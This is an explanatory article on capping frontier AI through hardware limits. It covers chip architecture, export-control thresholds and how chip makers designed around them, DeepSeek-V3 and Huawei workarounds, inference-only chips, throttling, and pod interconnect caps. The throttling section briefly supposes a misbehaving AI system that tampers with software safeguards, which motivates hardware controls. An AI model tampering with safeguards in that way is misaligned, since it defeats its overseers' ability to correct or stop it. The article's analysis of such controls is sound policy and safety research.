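# Limiting AI capabilities by hardware architecture, mobility or upgradability

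## What a technology-based limit is and what it would have to hold down

A technology-based limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about the kind of hardware people may build, own or run. It might restrict how chips work, how they connect, where they may be located, or whether their owners may alter them after installation. It is one of several proposals for slowing or limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those models depend on very large numbers of specialised processors. A rule about processors looks easier to enforce than one about software, because inspectors can find and count processors, while anyone can copy a program in seconds. It is much less certain that such a rule can also limit what the software achieves.

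The distinction behind the term comes from arms control, which has long separated limits on number from limits on kind. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, a briefing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes it as "number versus character or function". The New START treaty of 2010 limited number by allowing the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 launchers each. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited kind by banning ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Arms controllers call this a qualitative limit. *How to control?*, a chapter of an online arms control course, points out that the property under control was range. A missile in that band was illegal whether it carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

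Nuclear warheads were the real worry, but the ban covered a whole class of missile because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, see the same difficulty with military AI, since a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. Their suggestions include rules on physical features that outsiders can observe and owners cannot easily change, and restrictions on the chips themselves.

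### Kind, number, use and buyer

A rule on quantity counts chips or floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up a computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training through FLOP thresholds. A rule on use permits the hardware but forbids some activity on it, such as training a very large model without approval. A rule on buyers restricts who receives the hardware. The best-known example is the American export controls on AI chips for China, in force since October 2022, although officials use a performance threshold to decide which chips need a licence. A technology-based limit would apply to any chip of a forbidden kind, even a single one that a trusted owner uses for harmless work.

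Treaties and government orders often combine numerical thresholds with restrictions on kind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed up to 100 interceptor launchers at each permitted site and prohibited interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. The American Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report computing clusters that met three criteria: a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and location in a single data centre. It did not prohibit these clusters, and a later order revoked it in January 2025.

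Devices built into chips can also be hard to classify as limits on technology or limits on use. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for features of data-centre AI hardware that serve a security or governance purpose. A counter that stops a chip when its licence runs out enforces a rule on use, but a law allowing only chips with such a counter would be a technology-based limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. One locks a fixed set of chips into a group that can barely communicate with chips outside it, which is a limit on kind. The other caps the number of connected chips at a level that depends on what the operator is permitted to do, which comes close to a limit on use.

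### Architecture, mobility, upgradability

Architecture covers the design of individual chips and how they connect. The locked group just described is usually called a pod, a small number of chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers typically spread training over thousands of chips, so limiting pods to about a hundred chips may block a large training run while leaving each pod enough hardware to run most finished models.

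Mobility limits restrict where chips may be and whether they may move. They might confine AI chips to registered data centres, much as the ABM Treaty confined interceptors to named sites on land. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) pairs a central register of chips with location checks on the chips themselves to cap how much hardware anyone holds. The cap would be hard to enforce if chips could leave after an inspector had counted them.

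Upgradability is about change after installation, whether to the hardware, the software that controls it or the model that runs on it. The START treaty of 1991 placed a similar limit on missiles by banning new types of heavy intercontinental missile. AI systems, however, can be changed very quickly. Lamberth and Scharre observe that where the difference between permitted and forbidden lies in software, a state can install an update once the inspectors have gone. One remedy they mention is to fix the permitted function in read-only memory or in a chip wired for a single task. Hardware can also change after installation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI machines, included systems without an adequate network because owners can add the networking equipment fairly easily. A limit on architecture therefore usually needs a limit on upgrades as well, since rewiring can turn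 a pod into a different kind of system.

### How hardware turns into capability

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A cluster is a large number of AI chips working as one system. A model is a network of simple mathematical units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This process repeats many times over an enormous body of text, images or other data. The trained weights are stored in a file, which makes up the model together with the code to run it.

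The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. With current methods, the chips must also exchange data very fast throughout, so the links between them matter as much as the chips.

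Post-training is everything developers do to improve the model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers can also use distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training.

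Running a finished model to produce output is called inference. Someone who already has the model's weights can run a single copy on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that this takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Inference still accounts for most AI computation overall, because companies serve millions of users at once.

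Computation became a stand-in for capability because of regularities called scaling laws. A model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next word, falls as a power of the computation spent on training. In simplified form, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and a and b are positive constants fitted to experiments. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b), so the improvement is predictable but shrinks in absolute terms with every step. Developers have acted on this relationship by using far more computation. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The price-performance of GPUs doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

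Scaling laws predict a model's loss, its performance on the training objective, much better than they predict particular skills, some of which have appeared suddenly. Lawmakers have still based thresholds on training computation, because it is known before anyone can test the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities".

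### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable

These three words recur throughout the literature on governing AI through computing power, or "compute". Sastry and colleagues gave the standard account of them.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, and two people cannot use the same processing power at the same moment. Ideas are harder to restrict, as the American government found when it tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because engineers can count chips and measure their speed, memory capacity and communication rate. Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property,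 the concentration of supply. When they wrote, a single company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced.

In the same comparison, trained models, as opposed to the hardware, rank low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The computation is quantifiable in the sense that someone could measure it, but so far outsiders have seldom done so.

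### The argument for a cap

To get from these properties to the conclusion that a hardware rule would cap the most advanced AI, an advocate needs four premises:

1. Frontier capability needs hardware of a recognisable kind.
2. A rule can define that kind so that the definition stays fixed and nobody can assemble the equivalent from permitted parts.
3. Capability does not reach permitted hardware by way of software.
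4. Inspectors can detect breaches in time.

Each of them is an empirical claim, and they call for different sorts of evidence.

The evidence that leading models need recognisable hardware comes from the record of what developers have used to train them and from the physical features of the chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, argues that current AI chips are easy to tell from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits, though it acknowledges that designs will change. Economic modelling of scaling gives a reason to doubt that this need will last. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue from the diminishing returns in scaling laws that models with small budgets will come to approach the best ones. If so, capability near the frontier would no longer require exceptional hardware.

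Whether a definition can stay fixed depends partly on how chip makers respond to a threshold and on the results of experiments in training one model across slow or distant connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects limits on networking to lose force as those training methods improve. Past weapons bans also show how a definition can leave a gap. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. Germany's first large-scale chlorine attack, at Ypres, released the gas from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. The drafters had named a delivery method when their concern was the gas. The later ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, whatever their power. A technology-based limit cannot do the same, because it has to name physical properties.

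The claim about software depends on different measurements: how much computation a fixed level of performance requires each year (algorithmic progress), how much capability fine-tuning and distillation add relative to the hardware they need, and how often weights are leaked or stolen. Extra computation at inference also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can reason at length or make repeated attempts. A machine one hundredth the size could then do that training in the same time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes a related point about distillation, which lets a smaller model keep much of the performance of a large training run done elsewhere.

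Detection must come in time. Miller explains that arms controllers traditionally called verification effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. The time needed to discover a violation therefore has to be compared with breakout time, the time it takes to move from compliance to a prohibited capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) gives a figure for breakout time: the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state that only needed to reconnect chips it already owned would presumably move faster. Evidence on the speed of discovery comes from engineering tests of verification devices and from the record of earlier treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) found that the treaty record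 is mixed. The strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, but an earlier one, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon in spite of it.

### A cap, a delay or a warning

A limit that fails to cap AI may still be worth having, depending on what its authors wanted from it.

A permanent cap would hold capability below some level for good. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which calls for hard global limits on AI computation and opposes building superintelligence, comes closest to this aim. A permanent cap is the most demanding of the three, because all four premises must stay true for as long as it is supposed to last. Even slow capability gains from software would eventually defeat it.

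If the aim is delay, the same leak is tolerable, and what matters is how many months or years the limit adds. Most proposals have this more modest aim. The superintelligence agreement mentioned above is meant to last until development can proceed safely, and Finke models a ceiling on training computation that rises in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. He expects progress to continue under the ceiling, even if it is set below the amounts that developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms will keep improving models. How long a ceiling would delay progress is disputed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that such ceilings alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

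Earlier warning is the least demanding goal for a limit. If a prohibited capability requires a prohibited machine, other states that detect the machine being built gain time to object, negotiate or prepare. The INF Treaty provided such time even though its ban eventually failed. The United States publicly raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2014 and had five years to press that specific complaint before it left the treaty in 2019. This kind of warning depends mainly on recognisable hardware and timely detection, and it would not reveal a model that improves on permitted chips.

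## Limits on what a single chip can do

American export controls are the longest test so far of whether a rule can define AI hardware in a way that chip makers can't get around. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, defines restricted chips by their measurable properties. Chip makers have responded to each version of the definition by designing new products that fall outside it. The controls don't limit which chips American companies can use, so they are not a worldwide cap. But a treaty that set a ceiling on chips would need a similar definition, and the same engineers would try to design around it.

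### How the law measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip gets through short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length puts both on one scale. The formal definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

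Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, the chip used for many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparse" data, where the chip can skip zeros. The law uses the rate for dense data, which is half that, or 989.5 trillion. The TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The TPP is the same for 8-bit operations, because the chip performs twice as many per second at half the bit length.

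A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a specified dense rate of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of it switched off. The idle circuits still count as area, so its density is only 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The October 2023 rule put a chip in the stricter category if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower category began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP was 32 below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was just below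 3.2.

### Rules and redesigns

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure calculated much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre chip, scored 4,992 and communicated at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it also slowed the links on the H100 and sold the result as the H800.

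The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition and basing the chip criteria on TPP and performance density. The density criterion was meant to stop chipmakers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had faster memory than the H100. Since the rule no longer restricted links, Nvidia also restored the H100's full link bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

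| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

The H20's faster memory mattered a good deal because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. Memory speed often limits this work more than arithmetic speed does. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the H20 would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, although its TPP was less than a sixth as high.

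American officials took more than a year to act on memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip. The control covered only memory sold separately, so it did not apply to the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, now needed a licence. By August it had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

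On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and considerably faster memory. In about two years, the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip that the US government would license for China had risen from 2,368 to 15,832.

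### The rule in force in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets the terms for those sales. An exporter can get a case-by-case review, instead of the earlier presumption of denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit covers all the working memory the chip reaches, on or off the package, unless the traffic already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by moving the memory elsewhere. The rule doesn't cap interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must declare it.

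This policy limits both the kind of chip that can be sent to China and the quantity. The combined TPP of the chips sent there may not exceed half that of the same product shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from every shipment to confirm the declared figures. This is about as reliable as verification of a chip's properties can be, because the laboratory can test the chip directly. But the testing takes place before export, so the laboratory cannot check how the buyer later connects or uses the chips.

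Officials also seem to have set the thresholds to fit existing chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's analysis, puts the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800, within one per cent of the limit. By contrast, engineers designed the H20 to fit a limit that already existed.

The January policy did not change the definition of a controlled chip. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a guide to the newest rules, still describes the main category in terms of TPP and performance density. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the bureau published a further rule on 19 November 2026, covering remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the bureau had never enforced. The new rule uses TPP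 as a unit of quantity, requiring a licence to supply data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes another change, aimed at chip factories. The rules presume that certain advanced logic chips fall into the strictest category if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, and the November rule gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The presumption helps because nobody can measure a chip's performance before it is made, so the factory would otherwise have to trust the designer's figures.

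The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that, as of mid-November, Nvidia could ship the H200 and H20 to vetted Chinese companies but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. By then the American threshold was no longer the main obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite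 US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, relaying Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports; China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Cruisers built up to the limit

A century ago, naval designers similarly built up to a treaty limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited how many battleships each of five powers could keep, but it restricted cruisers only by size and armament, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Few cruisers of the time were near that size. Britain did not want to scrap its new Hawkins class, and the limits left room for those ships, which were just under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. Within a few years all five powers were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because anything smaller would have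 been outmatched.

The treaty limited a ship's weight without fuel, so designers cut weight from everything else. They thinned the armour and, in some navies, replaced rivets with welds. Some ships were still well over the limit, and their governments did not admit it.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the number of heavy cruisers, which it defined as cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. The United States was allowed 18, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan then built the Mogami class, with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches on mountings designed with 8-inch replacements in mind. Japan fitted the bigger guns at the end of the decade, after leaving the treaty system. The United States responded to the Mogami class with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns on roughly 10,000 tons.

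Like the Mogami-class cruisers, Nvidia's H800 was as strong as possible in every respect that the rules did not measure. The treaty's ceiling on each ship had also become a standard size, and navies competed on the number of ships and on whatever the treaty left out. Still, the naval limits had some effect, since nobody openly built 14,000-ton heavy cruisers like those the United States produced during the Second World War while the limits lasted. A cruiser took about three years to build, which gave the naval powers time to react to each other's designs, whereas Nvidia brought out the A800 in weeks.

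### DeepSeek-V3: a strong model on restricted chips

The effect of a chip limit depends on what people can do with the permitted chips. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with full arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

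The whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training accounted for 2.664 million of these and took less than two months on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours on unrestricted H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat that model on most benchmarks and roughly matched GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

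Most of the saving came from the design of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the pre-training hours, each chip averaged some 340 trillion operations per second, about 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak. That is normal for a large training run, so the slower links had not left the chips idle.

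This took a lot of engineering. Experts on different machines have to exchange data constantly, and according to the report, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that does both at once. They sent each token to at most four machines and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves the data to store and move compared with the usual 16 bits. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on every chip, or 15 per cent, to manage communication. In the report, they complained about this loss and asked chip makers for dedicated hardware to do the job.

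The 2022 rule failed as a cap in this case because it restricted only one property of the chips, and software made up for most of that restriction. Whether it caused a delay is less clear. DeepSeek-V3 arrived about seven months after the model it matched, but nobody can say how much of that gap came from the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that having few chips hurt more than having altered ones. The revised rule of October 2023 would also have stopped the chips used in this case. Later Chinese models are a less clear test, since The Indian Express mentions a study that found signs in their published weights of training on banned Blackwell chips.

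### Huawei: many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones

The Chinese electronics company Huawei compensated for the difference in chip quality by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, on sale in 2025, connects 384 of its Ascend 910C processors through optical links. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that was then the strongest system of its kind.

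| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 780 | 2,500 |
| 16-bit speed of the system (trillion operations per second) | about 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Power | about 559 kW | about 145 kW |

Each Huawei chip was less than a third as fast as its rival. Huawei's system used more than five times as many chips, which made it about 1.7 times as fast on paper, but it drew almost four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. In September 2025 Huawei announced a far larger machine, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips and a planned peak of 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. By that measure it would equal about 4,000 H100s.

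Ansari lists this kind of aggregation among the things that export controls are wrongly assumed to prevent. The same arithmetic would apply to a worldwide ceiling. If a treaty banned every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a developer would need about 3.3 chips just under the line to replace one H100, or 330,000 to replace a cluster of 100,000. The larger cluster would cost more, use more electricity, and need many more cables and switches, but a government or one of the larger companies could still build it. China has been adding power stations quickly, so needing 2.3 times as much electricity would be more an inconvenience than a barrier. A ceiling on single chips therefore does little unless another rule restricts how many of them can work together.

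Low output held Huawei back more than chip quality did. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would produce no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would match about 158,000 H100s. In 2024, Nvidia sold 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation to the four largest American cloud companies. Huawei's shortage came largely from separate controls on chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory, which limit what a country can produce regardless of chip design. These controls seem to have caused a real delay, though perhaps a shrinking one. By August 2026, James was describing the Chinese market as already cornered by domestic chips.

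### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Another kind of limit would restrict what a chip can be used for, rather than its speed. If most of the world's AI chips could run trained models but not train new ones, people could keep using AI while inspectors monitored the few places with training hardware.

Training a model takes more computation and far more memory than running it. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, while training takes about six because the chip must also work backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. A common training method uses 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weights, their corrections and a running history of past corrections, compared with one or two bytes for running the model. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes for training and 70 to 140 gigabytes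 for running.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) describes a chip of this sort, Google's first tensor processing unit, which entered service in 2015. It could do 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, which were precise enough to run finished models but too coarse for the training methods of the day. Google's next version, in 2017, could both train and run models. Buyers generally prefer a chip that does both, which is one reason the separation between the two kinds of chip has not lasted on its own.

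A ban on high-precision arithmetic would not prevent the training of large models, because they can be trained at low precision. DeepSeek-V3 was trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with results close to those of an 8-bit run. Limits on memory or on links between chips look harder to get around, because training requires more memory than running a model and constant communication between chips. But these limits would also hurt legitimate use, because the largest models need several connected chips just to run.

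The strictest design builds the model into the circuit. In early 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced a chip with the weights of a small Llama model built into the silicon. Nobody can load a different large model onto such a chip, let alone train one, although it supports small add-on adjustments. This is attractive for a regulator, but the owner has to buy new hardware whenever a better model appears, which could be every few months at the current pace of improvement.

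Even a perfect inference-only chip could help with training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating answers, which a grader then scores. Inference chips could generate the answers and pass the results to a smaller training machine. They could also generate training data for other models, or give an existing model more time to reason. A country that left the agreement with a large stock of these chips would already have some of the computing power it needed to develop more capable AI.

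### Slowing a chip while it runs

The limits described so far are fixed at the factory. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University study, proposes a chip that runs at full speed until a trusted authority, or a detector on the chip, orders it to slow down. The design is mainly meant for an AI system that misbehaves and can tamper with any software safeguard. Slowing the chip is intended as a less drastic response than switching it off completely.

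The researchers started from the fact that much of an AI chip's work is moving data. The processor cores share a store called the L2 cache, which sits between them and the main memory, and each core also has a small, fast memory of its own. The researchers compared ways of restricting these parts, the main memory and the on-chip network, and settled on four controls. They tested each control on the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work, both when the chip reads the prompt, which it does all at once, and when it writes the answer token by token. The figures below show how much speed the chip loses when a control cuts a resource to one eighth or makes a delay eight times as long.

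| Control | What it does | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | closes most of the cache to new data | 80% | 3% |
| L2 latency | holds each request before it enters the cache | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | limits how often the cache may reply | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory ports | lets each core reach fewer parts of its memory at once | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases much, so an authority would have to combine several to slow an entire service. Most combinations slow it less than expected from their separate effects, because once one bottleneck limits speed, the other adds little delay. A few slow it more than expected, such as a smaller cache with slower main memory.

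Each control adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Three of them take full effect on prompt reading within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts the upper figure to about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated clock rate of 1,410 megahertz it is nearer 57 microseconds. The controls generally slowed six ordinary programs, in fields such as graphics and scientific computing, far less than they slowed the language model. The exception was a physics-style calculation that relies on shared memory. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly every program.

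All of these results come from a simulator imitating an A100, a chip from 2020. Nobody has built the controls into silicon. Ma and Forzani expect the general pattern to carry over to newer chips but concede that the exact effects may differ. They tested the controls on three open models as they ran, but not during training. Their threat model also assumes that no adversary can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical possession of it. That assumption is reasonable for a misbehaving AI program but much weaker for a state with its own chip laboratories. The study treats detecting the behaviour that should trigger the throttle as a separate research problem.

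The larger difficulty with using throttling to limit frontier AI is that a throttled model can still give answers of the same quality if it takes longer, as Ma and Forzani acknowledge. In an emergency, that delay may be what the operators need. But a developer with months to spare could wait, or spread the work over five chips that each run at a fifth of their normal speed.

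## Limits on how many chips can work together

A limit on connections would restrict how quickly chips can exchange data with each other, but not how fast each chip can be. The chips in a large training run share results every few seconds, while a pod of chips running a finished model sends and receives little more than text. Slow links between pods should therefore block large training runs and barely affect ordinary use. The main threat to this approach is training methods that need far less communication, which have improved quickly since 2023.

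### What the chips exchange

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on a single H800 would have taken about 300 years, and the model would not have fitted in the chip's memory. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips. They usually divide it in several ways at once, and each way sends different data over the links between chips.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each train on a different share of the text. Each copy computes a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one number for every weight. The copies then average their gradients so they all make the same change and stay identical. This exchange happens once per training step, and the amount of data exchanged is about the size of the model.

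Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model across chips. The chips must combine their partial results at every layer, many times per step, so this method needs the fastest links.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of a model on different chips. Each chip passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next, and corrections later pass back through the chips in reverse order. The amount of data sent between chips depends on how many tokens the model processes and how many numbers represent each token between layers.

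Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain how developers match these methods to the network. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, compared with tens between servers. Tensor parallelism therefore stays inside the server, while the other two methods can run between servers. Meta combined all three, plus a method for long texts, to train its 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. DeepSeek left out tensor parallelism for V3 because the H800 had slower links.

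In this kind of training, all the chips also have to wait for the slowest one at every step. Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty chips or memory.

### Fixed sets and pods

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the "fixed set" in January 2024. Their paper, catalogued in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, looked for technical features that could exempt chips from American export controls. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had invited comments on its controls. Ansari traces the idea of keeping communication outside an authorised pod below 1 GB/s to a request like this.

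In a fixed set, the manufacturer authorises each chip to communicate at full speed only with the other chips in its pod. A secure component checks the chips' identities and disables them if someone adds another chip or alters the controlling software. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner needs a secure way to replace them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists this as an unsolved problem. It also warns that a few compromised devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between pods, in which case an attacker would not have to defeat the protection on every chip.

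Nobody has built chips that limit how many of them can work together. Ansari considers limits built into the chip speculative, but considers limits imposed through the surrounding network achievable in the near term.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a version of this limit that would use special networking equipment and so could cover chips already in service. In their example, the 128 chips in a pod are connected by links of at least 400 gigabits per second, but the pod's connection to the outside carries only 1 megabit per second in each direction. A physical switch changes the equipment between this slow mode and normal speed.

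Inspectors could check the switches and cables on random visits and monitor them by camera between visits. They would not need to see the model, its code or its training data, which makes the scheme easier for a rival government to accept. But they would have to rule out hidden connections, because a link as fast as a good 5G connection could let a pod join a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They rate the whole scheme as highly feasible and expect development to take less than two years.

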